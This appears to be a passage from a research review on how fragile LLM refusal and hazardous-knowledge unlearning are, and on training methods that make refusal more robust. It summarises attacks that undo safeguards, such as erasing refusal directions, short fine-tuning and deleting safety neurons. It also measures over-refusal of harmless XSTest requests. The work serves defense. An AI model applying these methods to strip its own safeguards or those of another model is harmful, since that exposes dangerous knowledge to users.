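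Random changes can also make a model safer. Peng and colleagues found that slight changes to the weights made existing jailbreak prompts much less effective. This is probably because attackers had fitted many of these prompts closely to the original weights.

Larger models may tolerate random changes better but be more sensitive to changes in particular directions. Peng and colleagues found a wider basin in a larger model. In Li and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5, raising a steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction by 0.1 lowered harmful compliance per unit of steering strength by about 13 points in the 7-billion-parameter model, 18 in the 14-billion one and 19 in the 32-billion one. This comparison is rough because the steering vectors may differ in length between models.

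Engineers introduce other errors when they approximate a model's calculations to make it faster. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested seven such methods on ten models in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs* (2025). Some methods replace functions inside the model with polynomials, some set more of its activity to zero, and others store the activity with less precision. The methods consistently made the models less safe but had little effect on their usefulness. Refusal was therefore more fragile than general ability, as it was with random vectors. Setting activity to zero is the closest of these to removing random neurons, but such methods usually remove the weakest activity rather than a random selection.

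### Harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on new data, can weaken refusal even when nobody intends it to. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on ten harmful examples undermined refusal in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2. Xiong and colleagues note that Qi's team also found that common harmless data sets could weaken it. Wei and colleagues saw the same effect in Llama-2, even when they froze its most safety-relevant weights.

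Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, yet it does more harm than larger random changes, probably because of the direction of the change. *AsFT* (2025) reports that the basin is wide along the line between a model's weights before and after safety training, but narrow along a harmful direction perpendicular to it. In a model with seven billion weights, a random direction has an average absolute cosine of about 0.00001 with any fixed direction, so random noise barely moves the model along the narrow direction. Fine-tuning moves the weights in whatever direction reduces errors on the training data, and that direction can lead out of the basin even if the data are harmless.

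Harmless fine-tuning is therefore a poor example of random damage, because it doesn't change the weights in a random direction, even though the harm to refusal is unintended. Peng and colleagues found that refusal survives as long as fine-tuning keeps the weights inside the basin. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) points out that a single large update can push a model out of the basin, while many small updates might not, because the basin has a sharp edge. Random-noise tests on Qwen2.5-7B in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that the size of the basin also depends on how developers fine-tune the model.

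The choice of fine-tuning data matters too. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-Tuning on Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan et al., 2025) tested fine-tuning on harmless examples chosen because they were unusual for their data set, in experiments on seven models. Because of this deliberate selection, the damage resembles targeted removal more than random failure.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found surprisingly large differences in measured safety after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. A single fine-tuning run is therefore weak evidence, as is a single random set of neurons.

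### Removing random neurons

Adding a random vector changes essentially every coordinate of the residual stream, and adding noise to the weights changes every weight. Random failure in a network, by contrast, removes only a few nodes. The proper equivalent in a model is removing random neurons, attention heads or features, and few experiments report how this affects refusal.

The closest match is a control experiment in *GateBreaker* (2025), which tested eight safety-trained mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a layer contains many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only some of them. The intact models complied with 7.4% of harmful requests on average. Removing selected neurons, on average 2.6% of those in the affected layers, raised this to 64.9%. Removing random neurons gave rates of 7.8% and 11.8% in two versions of the control, so random removal raised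 compliance by at most 8% as much as targeted removal did.

Smaller controls agree. Refusal hardly changed when Liu and colleagues removed random neurons or when Prakash and colleagues removed random SAE features.

The main exception is the Qwen-2.5-7B model that Yu and colleagues tested, where one random draw nearly doubled harmful compliance. That model had only been pretrained, so its refusals may have been weaker to begin with.

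In all these experiments, the random removal was only a control for a small targeted one, so it took out a few percent of the neurons at most. The results suggest that refusal usually survives random losses of that size, but they don't show how much more it could survive. Randomly removing about 12% of the neurons made Llama-3.1-8B fail all of Ji and colleagues' tests, so language models clearly can't withstand the loss of most of their parts, unlike some heavy-tailed networks.

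A better test would remove a growing share of random neurons, with many draws at each step, and measure whether refusal or general ability fails first. If refusal lasted until the model could no longer write sensibly, random loss would create little danger, because the model would by then be unable to give a useful harmful answer. If refusal failed earlier, some damaged models would still be capable but would no longer refuse. Random vectors and approximate arithmetic can produce a mild form of this. Existing random-removal controls are too small to show whether removing random neurons would do the same.

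## Unlearning and how easily removed knowledge returns

A model that refuses to discuss dangerous viruses may still know a lot about them, so anything that ends the refusal exposes the knowledge. Unlearning is further training meant to remove the knowledge itself from a trained model. If it succeeds, the removal is very selective. But unlearning also trains the model to fail on certain questions, and that new behavior may be as easy to remove as refusal.

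*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that most of this research uses. It has several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover knowledge that is close to what an attacker would need but leave out the most dangerous details.

### How representation misdirection works

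Li and colleagues also introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which uses two collections of text. The forget set contains text about what the model should lose, such as research papers on dangerous viruses, and the retain set is ordinary text from Wikipedia. Before training, the researchers draw a random vector u of length one, which stays fixed throughout, and keep a frozen copy of the original model.

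At each step, the model reads a text from each set, and the researchers compare its activity at one layer with two targets. For the forget text, the target is always c·u, where the number c sets the length. For the retain text, the target is whatever the frozen copy produces. Training then adjusts the weights in that layer and the two before it to lower

loss = average of ‖h_new − c·u‖² over the forget text + α × average of ‖h_new − h_old‖² over the retain text

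Here h_new is the activation at a given token in the model being trained, h_old is the activation at that token in the frozen copy, and α sets the weight given to preserving the other knowledge.

Suppose the activity has only two numbers, and let u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so the target is (6, 8). A token in the forget text with activity (3, 1) contributes 3² + 7² = 58 to the loss. If training moves its activity to (5, 7), the contribution falls to 2. If a token in the retain text drifts from (2, −1) to (2.1, −1), that adds 0.01α to the loss, or 1 if α is 100. The forget token's activity is now almost three times as long. Li and colleagues found that later layers have trouble processing such long vectors.

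In Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, RMU reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on the computer security questions from 44.0% to 28.2%. The MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Two larger models gave similar results. But Zephyr-7B also did much worse on MMLU's virology and computer security sections, which cover introductory material that Li and colleagues wanted to keep. They blame the retain set, since Wikipedia text does little to help the model separate harmless virology from harmful virology.

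Li and colleagues wrote that because the method changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

### Switching off features and weights

If a model kept its dangerous knowledge in a few parts, developers could remove those parts. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) describes several attempts to do this by pruning the weights that encode the knowledge or searching for neurons associated with it.

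Li and colleagues tested one localized method, selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for other text. It lowered Zephyr's accuracy on the biology questions by 13.5 points and its MMLU score by 17.4, so it damaged general knowledge more than its target. RMU lowered biology accuracy by 32.5 points and the MMLU score by one point.

In principle, SAE features offer a more precise target. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) clamps chosen features, forcing them to a set value when they become active. Researchers can see which features they have changed, whereas RMU's weight changes are hard to interpret. Farrell and colleagues reported in 2024 that setting biology features to zero was ineffective and that negative values were necessary. They also found that clamping several features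 at once had side effects at least as large as RMU's.

Clamping to a negative value pushes the model away from a subject, which is closer to steering than to removal. It also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who can run the model without the clamp can recover the knowledge. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) tries to combine the two approaches. It argues that RMU disturbs activity regardless of which features carry the knowledge, and proposes a more selective version.

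### Gone or only blocked?

A low test score can't show whether a model has lost a fact or merely fails to use it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) give a strict definition of losing a fact, which requires zero mutual information between the weights after unlearning and the correct answer. For example, if a model has lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should hold no clue as to whether the year was 1948 or 1949.

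Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an experiment on Llama 3 8B. They collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made the model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. The retraining could not have taught the model the remaining facts, so any accuracy above chance must have come from information still in the weights.

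Deeb and Roger gave the original model the same retraining as a control. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models scored at least 88% as high as this control with each of three unlearning methods. That ratio somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. A model that had lost everything would still score 25% by guessing. If the control scored 70%, that would be a ratio of 36%, while a ratio of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which is 81% of the way from guessing to the control.

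The result was different for invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had added to the model by fine-tuning. After two of the methods, the ratio stayed below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so those two methods had removed most of what the model knew about them. RMU did not remove most of that knowledge. Tests that use recently added facts can therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

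In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked whether unlearning is harder to undo than refusal training. They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B. One was trained with RMU and another with negative preference optimization (NPO), which makes the answers to be forgotten less likely. The third, the control, was trained only to refuse questions on the same subjects. Accuracy on the biology questions was 64.4% in the original model and between 27.9% and 29.9% in the three versions. To test for hidden knowledge, Łucki and colleagues scored whichever of the four options the model assigned the highest probability, even if it would have refused to answer.

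The table shows how much of the lost accuracy came back, calculated as

share recovered = (accuracy after the change − accuracy before it) / (accuracy of the original model − accuracy before the change)

| Change | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the answer from an intermediate layer | 6% | 26% | 56% |
| Putting an optimized text before the question | 70% | 47% | 58% |
| Deleting selected weights | 70% | 31% | 62% |
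| Erasing a direction at each layer | 101% | 45% | 62% |
| Training on ten examples without the tested facts | 92% | 66% | 80% |

RMU hides knowledge from anyone reading the intermediate layers much better than refusal training does, but four of the five changes undid RMU more completely. Li and colleagues had reported that an automated search for adversarial text had not succeeded against RMU after 2,500 steps but took fewer than 50 against the original model. Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to unlearned models and recovered 70% of the loss, so the earlier failure was due to a weakness in the search. The changes undid NPO the least, but NPO had already lowered the model's MMLU score by six points.

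The scores can reflect clues in the answer options as well as dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right. A model that scores 30% has apparently stopped using such clues too, and part of any recovery may come from using them again. This matters most for NPO, where four of the five changes brought accuracy to 46% or less. Using the clues again can't explain the 64.7% that the RMU model reached when Łucki and colleagues erased its directions.

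Picking the right option is also easier than giving a useful answer. After RMU, Zephyr produces gibberish when a prompt touches on a hazardous subject. Some of the optimized texts got it to converse again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

### Sixteen steps of training

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved each at several strengths, for 65 models in total. They then tried 11 ways of recovering the biology knowledge. Five changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model's weights or activity. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions for four of the unlearning methods, and a conversation score from 0 to 1.

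| Method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Prompts recovered little of the lost accuracy, but tampering recovered most of it for every method except TAR. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points. Representation rerouting had the best balance of forgetting and general ability, yet tampering reversed 91% of its effect.

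TAR is designed to withstand further training, and only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the accuracy of a model trained with it by more than ten points. But the model could barely hold a conversation, so Che and colleagues see little merit in its resistance.

Some of these attacks trained the model on biology papers, which might have taught it something new. The original model gained only one point from tampering, but it already knew the material, so its small gain can't rule out new learning in the unlearned model. Deeb and Roger's independent facts and retraining on other subjects provide stronger evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) also found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored performance after RMU and another method.

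### Is the block a single point of failure?

In RMU, the block on unlearned knowledge is close to a single point of failure. Łucki and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Arditi and Chughtai erased one direction at all layers of an RMU model, raising its accuracy to 54.2% and recovering 70% of the accuracy lost to unlearning. Łucki and colleagues used a separate direction for each layer and recovered all of the lost accuracy without lowering the MMLU score. Removing the block was therefore very selective, as erasing the refusal direction is.

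This is unsurprising given the design of RMU, which pushes the activity on all hazardous text towards one vector. If training had reached that target exactly, every hazardous token would have the same activity after the chosen layer, and later layers would have no information left to use. Either some of the original information survived alongside the disturbance, or erasing directions in the earlier layers kept the disturbance from forming, and in both cases the knowledge was still in the weights.

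NPO fits the description less well. Erasing directions recovered only 45% of the loss and lowered the MMLU score from 52.1% to 45.6%. Its block may be more spread out, or more of the knowledge may really be gone, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

None of the blocks depends on a handful of weights. The sets that Łucki and colleagues deleted made up 0.9% of the weights for RMU, 2.0% for NPO and 2.4% for refusal training. Even 0.9% of a seven-billion-weight model is more than 60 million weights. Their main results don't include a control that deletes the same number of random weights, so it is uncertain how much these particular weights matter. As with refusal, the bottleneck seems to be a signal that many weights help to produce.

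Deeb and Roger's results also suggest a shared block. Retraining a model on some facts brought back unrelated ones, which is hard to explain if each fact is blocked separately. Deeb and Roger concede that their test might fail if each fact were blocked in a different part of the model. To make the test harder, they built a model that withheld some invented birthdays but still gave others. Retraining raised its accuracy on the withheld birthdays from 35% to 83%. However, the blocking took place in the second half of that model's layers, so the experiment doesn't cover blocks scattered throughout a model.

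Che and colleagues also found that three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked on the 65 models. Attacks that look different therefore seem to exploit a few common weaknesses, although the factors are patterns in the results rather than directions inside a model.

### Unlearning that resists small changes

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes the weakness in terms of a model's weights. NPO leaves the weights in a narrow valley, where the loss is low but a small step in the wrong direction raises it sharply and reverses the unlearning. Refusal has a similar sharp edge at the border of its safety basin. One remedy is to train the model against the most damaging small change. If w stands for the weights and δ for a small change to them, training looks for the w that minimizes

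(largest forget loss at w + δ, over all small δ) + α × (retain loss at w)

where the forget loss is high when the model still gives the unwanted answers. According to the survey, NPO trained in this way matches the robustness of TAR with far less computation. That would be useful if the model also stayed fluent, which TAR did not in Che and colleagues' tests. But the training only prepares a model for changes up to a certain size. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that this kind of method deteriorated considerably when retraining went on for longer.

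Two other papers propose different explanations for why unlearned knowledge returns. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as the reason that harmless data can undo unlearning, which would mean that the form of the examples matters as well as their subject. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that the minor components of a model's internal activity, the directions along which it varies comparatively little, matter for resistance to relearning. A method aimed at the most prominent directions could miss them.

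### Rebuilding the model without the knowledge

Lee and colleagues showed that even perfect behavior after unlearning does not guarantee that the knowledge is gone. They trained a small model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave almost identical outputs on text in both languages, so that the bilingual model appeared from its outputs to have forgotten Korean.

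Lee and colleagues next trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, and the bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which had no knowledge of Korean and was trained from random weights to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Imitation had changed how the bilingual model used its knowledge of Korean without removing that knowledge. The researchers got the same result with arithmetic, where they tried to remove multiplication and division.

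Developers already use distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues propose applying unlearning to a model and then distilling it into a new one. In some of their tests, the new model relearned the removed knowledge almost as slowly as a model trained from scratch on data filtered to exclude it.

Distilling into a completely new model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The starting weights for the repair are

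starting weights = (1 − m) × unlearned weights + m × s × random weights

where s sets the size of the random part. With m = 0 nothing changes, and with m = 1 and s = 1 the model starts from scratch. Raising m made relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest, this method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

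The method did less well on a more realistic model, Gemma-2-2B. With m = 0.25, it made the biology and computer security knowledge harder to restore but lowered the MMLU score by an average of 4.88 points, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

Damaging every weight in this way is a kind of untargeted removal, and it works here because nobody has to find the hidden knowledge. Distillation then restores only what still appears in the unlearned model's outputs.

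### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

O'Brien and colleagues removed the dangerous material before pretraining. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of specialized biology words. In the milder version, a small language model then reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The stricter version dropped every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the total. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered data and found no loss of ability outside biology.

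They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models that had undergone unlearning after pretraining. Training on Wikipedia text, which quickly undid one of the unlearning methods, did not improve the filtered models' scores, because they had no suppressed knowledge to recover.

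A filter will miss some dangerous documents. An alternative is to let the model learn the material but confine that knowledge to parts of the network that developers can delete afterwards. *Gradient Routing* (2024) does this by controlling which weights each piece of training text can change. Biology texts, for example, might update only a reserved group of weights, which developers set to zero after training.

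*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested an improved version on a model trained on Wikipedia. For a given loss of biology knowledge, the model kept more of its other knowledge than models trained on filtered data. Biology texts not labeled as such still changed mostly the weights reserved for biology, so the method tolerated labeling errors. Restoring the biology knowledge took seven times as many training steps as after RMU. With this method, developers deliberately create a part of the network whose removal destroys one ability and little else, which ordinary training seldom seems to produce.

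| Approach | Parameters | Longest retraining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven unlearning methods (Che and colleagues) | 8 billion | 16 steps | Most of the lost accuracy returned |
| TAR (Che and colleagues) | 8 billion | 16 steps | Most of the knowledge stayed blocked, but the model wrote poorly |
| Unlearning, then distillation into a new model (Lee and colleagues) | 100 million | 500 steps | Much slower relearning than after unlearning alone |
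| Filtered pretraining data (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | 10,000 steps | Strong resistance throughout |

The step counts are not directly comparable because the experiments used different models, data and amounts of text per step. No method can prevent a model from being taught the missing material, so the best possible result is that it learns the material no faster than a model that never knew it. Distillation and filtering come much closer to this than the other methods in the table.

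A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, their filtered models did well on questions about it. Adding an unlearning method called circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood further training combined with such a passage in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues note that when the passage comes from a search tool, the user could have found it without the model's help.

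## Training that spreads a behavior over more parts

Gradient routing confines dangerous knowledge to a part of the network that developers can delete. For refusal, developers want the opposite, a behavior that survives the deletion of any small part. Several research groups have tried similar methods to achieve this. During safety training, they switch off the parts that refusal relies on, so the model can learn to refuse only by using other parts. They then switch everything back on, and the finished model should be able to refuse using either set of parts.

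### Erasing every direction found so far

Coalson and Hong do this with directions, in ten rounds of three steps each.

1. They search for a direction that stops the current model from refusing when erased and makes it refuse when added. It must not be a mixture of directions from earlier rounds.
2. They build an operation that erases the new direction together with all the earlier ones, at every layer and every token.
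3. They train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests while this operation is active.

Erasing several directions one after another can fail if they are not at right angles. Let h = (3, 1, 2), r₁ = (1, 0, 0) and r₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Erasing r₁ gives (0, 1, 2). Erasing r₂ from that gives (−0.48, 0.36, 2), which has a component along r₁ again. Coalson and Hong therefore replace the directions with a set at right angles that covers the same space, here q₁ = (1, 0, 0) and q₂ = (0, 1, 0), and compute

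h' = h − (h·q₁)q₁ − (h·q₂)q₂

This gives (0, 0, 2), with nothing left along r₁, r₂ or any mixture of them.

Training that only rewarded refusal could produce a model that refuses everything, so the loss has two terms:

loss = refusal loss + λ × harmless loss

The refusal loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model, with the directions erased, gives to each token of a refusal. If training raises the first token's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the amount that token adds to the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.11. The harmless loss uses 4,700 harmless requests with nothing erased, and measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model. If the original model gave "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and the new model gives it 0.6, with the rest divided among the other tokens in the same proportions as before, the loss at that token is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) +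 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23.

When Coalson and Hong raised λ, the weight on the second term, from 0 to 2 in Gemma-2-2B, the share of harmless requests that the model answered rose from 40.8% to 94.5%, while harmful compliance rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. They chose λ = 1.

### Fewer harmful answers, some lost harmless ones

Coalson and Hong tested five models against six kinds of adversarial prompt. The table also shows how many of the requests in XSTest each model answered. XSTest is a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python program.

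| Model | Harmful compliance, original | Harmful compliance, trained | XSTest requests answered, original | XSTest requests answered, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

Harmful compliance fell by between 90.3% and 97.3%, to an average of 1.6%. Average accuracy on six tests of general ability fell by only about half a point. The trained models also answered fewer harmless requests, mainly those that resemble harmful ones. They answered 79.6% of the XSTest requests, which are of this kind, down from 92.4% before training, and 97.5% of ordinary instructions, down from 98.4%. Coalson and Hong report the average of the two rates, 88.5%.

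Latent adversarial training also makes models resistant to prompts. It repeatedly searches for the change in a model's activity that best provokes a harmful answer and trains the model to resist it. It reached 2.1%, and the 0.4-point difference from Coalson and Hong's result could be due to chance. Their models answered more harmless requests (88.5% against 77.6%), and their training needed about a fifth of the computation per step.

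### Do the new routes work as backups?

Coalson and Hong tested whether the new directions can replace one another by erasing all ten from the trained Llama-3-8B. Harmful compliance rose from zero to only 1%. They then trained a second version in which each round erased only the newest direction, so the model could still use the older ones. Erasing all ten of that version's directions raised harmful compliance to 97%.

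Both versions had learned several directions that could each provoke refusals when added, but the second version could not refuse without them. Finding many directions that can cause a behavior is therefore poor evidence that the model has backups for it. This fits the earlier finding that refusal in ordinary models fails open.

The ten directions came from the training, so a model might resist their removal and still depend on some other direction. Coalson and Hong therefore computed new refusal directions in four models, using two search methods, and erased each direction separately. Before training, erasing a direction led the models to give harmful answers to between 44% and 93% of requests. After training, three of the models gave harmful answers to at most 1.5%. In Llama-3-8B, one method found no useful direction, but the other found one whose erasure led to harmful answers to 17% of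 requests.

The last five of Llama-3-8B's ten directions were hardly active on harmful requests. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds of training taught the model to refuse in ways that no single direction in its activations captures. If so, erasing directions can't test those ways of refusing, which could have weak points of their own.

The routes also don't fail independently. Adversarial prompts weakened all five active directions at once. Optimized strings of text lowered each by 10% to 15%, while two other attacks lowered the first two directions by 53% to 58% and the other three by 25% to 45%. No attack suppressed all five, but extra routes protect less when part of the damage is shared.

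When Coalson and Hong forced the trained Llama-3-8B to begin its reply with 5 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, it still complied with 83.5% to 87.5% of requests. The rate was at most 5.5% in both Gemma models and Qwen2.5-14B. Llama-3-8B's refusals can thus survive the removal of ten directions and still depend on the first few words of the reply. Refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B similarly depends on the early part of the reply.

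### Training against the loss of one direction

Earlier methods erased a single direction. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) introduced ReFAT in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. ReFAT recomputes the refusal direction every four training steps and erases it at all layers for a random share of the harmful requests. The team compared ReFAT with training on the same data without erasure, then erased the refusal direction from the finished models.

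| Model | Harmful compliance, original | After ordinary refusal training | After ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

The comparison shows that the erasure itself helps, although in Gemma more than half of the improvement came from the extra refusal training. The side effect on compliance with XSTest requests was small, with a drop of four points in Mistral and a change of at most half a point in the other two models.

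Some adversarial prompts still worked, including ones that led the model to answer in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues had computed the direction from ordinary English requests, so the training may not have covered refusal in other kinds of language.

DeepRefusal, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, computes one direction before training and keeps it fixed. During training, it erases the direction at randomly chosen layers and, within those layers, at randomly chosen tokens. If both probabilities are 0.5, it erases the direction from a quarter of the positions. The method also trains the model to recover from harmful openings. Xie and colleagues tried updating the direction during training but found the results unstable.

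A model trained with random erasure could learn to write the same direction again in layers that the erasure skipped. That would be self-repair rather than a new route, and erasing the direction everywhere would defeat it. Coalson and Hong's results are compatible with this, but they don't prove it. When they erased newly computed directions from a Llama-3-8B trained with DeepRefusal, the harmful compliance rates were 16% and 37.5%, compared with 0% and 17% for their own method.

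Xie and colleagues report that DeepRefusal cuts the success rate of attacks by about 95% with minimal loss of ability. In later tests by Coalson and Hong, however, it made models refuse many more of the harmless requests in XSTest, and average compliance across five models fell from 92.4% to 59.6%. On a sixth model, Granite-4.1-8B, DeepRefusal resisted adversarial prompts slightly better than Coalson and Hong's own method, with harmful compliance of 0.7% against 1.9%, but the model answered only 38% of the XSTest requests, compared with 100% under their method.

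### Switching off heads and neurons

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* proposes switching off attention heads at random during safety training. Each head has a one-half chance of being switched off, and the outputs of the remaining heads are doubled to keep the total about the same. Any particular group of five heads is fully active only 3% of the time, so the model can't rely on it. All the heads stay on when the model trains on harmless requests.

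After training, the researchers ranked the heads again and removed those that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction. As they removed more heads, harmful answers increased much more gradually than in the original models. Adversarial prompts that had worked 38% to 100% of the time now worked at most 4% of the time in 14 of 16 tests, although one still worked 21% of the time in Qwen2-7B. On a demanding set of harmless requests, refusal rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. The main results compare the trained models only with the originals, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from dropping heads and how much from the extra safety training.

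In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) train a model to refuse harmful requests with selected neurons set to zero. To select them, they train a simple classifier at every layer to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, then take the 5% of neurons with the largest weights in it. An additional loss term keeps the model's predictions close to those it makes with the neurons active. The model learns an ordinary task, such as classifying film reviews, at the same time.

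A ranking of neurons goes out of date as refusal moves to other neurons, just as a ranking of network nodes does as hubs disappear. Gao and colleagues therefore repeat the selection every 200 steps. When they tested the finished Llama-3.1-8B with a published attack that removes safety neurons, the model gave harmful answers to 4% of requests. The rate was 26% when they updated the selection every 800 steps, and 29% when they chose the neurons with a different method and never updated them.

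Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, remove neurons gradually during training. They first compare a model's activity on pairs of nearly identical requests, one harmful and one harmless, and select the 1% of neurons in each layer whose activity differs most. They remove these, search again, and repeat until they have five sets. Training starts with only the most important neurons missing and removes more at regular intervals until all five sets are gone. At the end, they restore every neuron.

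The table compares the methods on Llama models with eight billion parameters.

| Method | Switched off in training | Removed in the test | Harmful answers after removal, original model | Harmful answers after removal, trained model | Harmless requests refused, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalson and Hong's method | All directions found so far | One new direction | 93% | 17% | 2%, 8% |
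| DeepRefusal | One fixed direction, at random places | One new direction | 93% | 37.5% | 2%, 30% |
| ReFAT | One direction, updated often | One direction | 53% | 10% | 3%, 2% |
| Head dropping | A random half of the heads | Top-ranked heads | Rose quickly | Rose slowly | 63%, 60% |
| NeuronGuard | 5% of neurons, updated | Safety neurons | 89% | 4% | Not reported |
| Addition by Subtraction | Five sets of neurons, gradually | Safety neurons, in five rounds | 0.81 | 0.11 | 5%, 1% |

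(The scores in the last row run from 0 to 1 and also reflect how useful the harmful answers are. The head-dropping experiment used a harder set of harmless requests.)

The rows differ in their attacks and judges, so they can't be used to rank the methods. But they show that training can make a behavior harder to remove without making the model refuse many more harmless requests.

### Does the model simply refuse more?

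A model that refuses nearly everything suspicious will also refuse after losing a direction. Coalson and Hong compared their method with others, including one that switches nothing off and only trains models to recover from harmful openings. In Llama-3-8B, harmful compliance after a new direction was erased averaged 9.0% with this recovery-only method and 8.5% with theirs. But the recovery-only model answered only 26% of the XSTest requests, compared with 92% for theirs.

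In Gemma-2-9B, the same comparison method left compliance with XSTest requests at 100% and gave much less protection. Erasing new directions still produced harmful answers to 22.5% and 42.5% of requests. An adversarial prompt that reverses the word order succeeded 82% of the time, the same rate as in the original model. The prompt weakened the refusal direction by 96.4%, and restoring the direction reduced harmful compliance to zero, so the model evidently still relied on that direction as a bottleneck for refusal.

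A removal test therefore means little unless the model is also tested on harmless requests. NeuronGuard reports accuracy on four ordinary tasks, such as sorting news and solving arithmetic problems, but none includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. Its safety loss also has no term that rewards answering such requests.

The XSTest figures for the other methods may be too favorable because the models were trained on the same type of request used to test them. Coalson and Hong trained on 200 XSTest requests and tested on 50 others, while ReFAT and Addition by Subtraction each used 150 for training and 100 for testing. The models might refuse more often when harmless requests sound dangerous in other ways.

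### Does switching off the right parts matter?

In the clearest control for this question, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko gave Gemma-2-2B the same safety training several times, changing only what they switched off during training. They then searched each trained model for safety neurons and removed them in five rounds.

| Switched off during training | Harmfulness score after removal |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.71 |
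| Nothing | 0.52 |
| Random neurons | 0.50 |
| All selected safety neurons from the start | 0.38 |
| Selected safety neurons, gradually | 0.23 |

The extra training alone accounted for about 40% of the improvement. Switching off the selected neurons accounted for most of the rest, and switching off random neurons added almost nothing. Head dropping seemed to work with heads chosen at random, but it removed half of all heads at a time, which is enough to disrupt almost any small group of them.

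Dashtbani and Dmitrienko argue that removing all the neurons at once damages the model's other abilities and leaves too little refusal behavior to build on, so the model would need more data and training to recover.

The training also protected against attacks it had not used. In the same model, erasing the refusal direction scored 0.08 after training, down from 0.80 before. The training worked less well in Llama-3.2-3B, where the score fell only from 0.57 to 0.30. In Qwen3-4B, a different method of finding and removing neurons still scored 0.44, down from 0.89.

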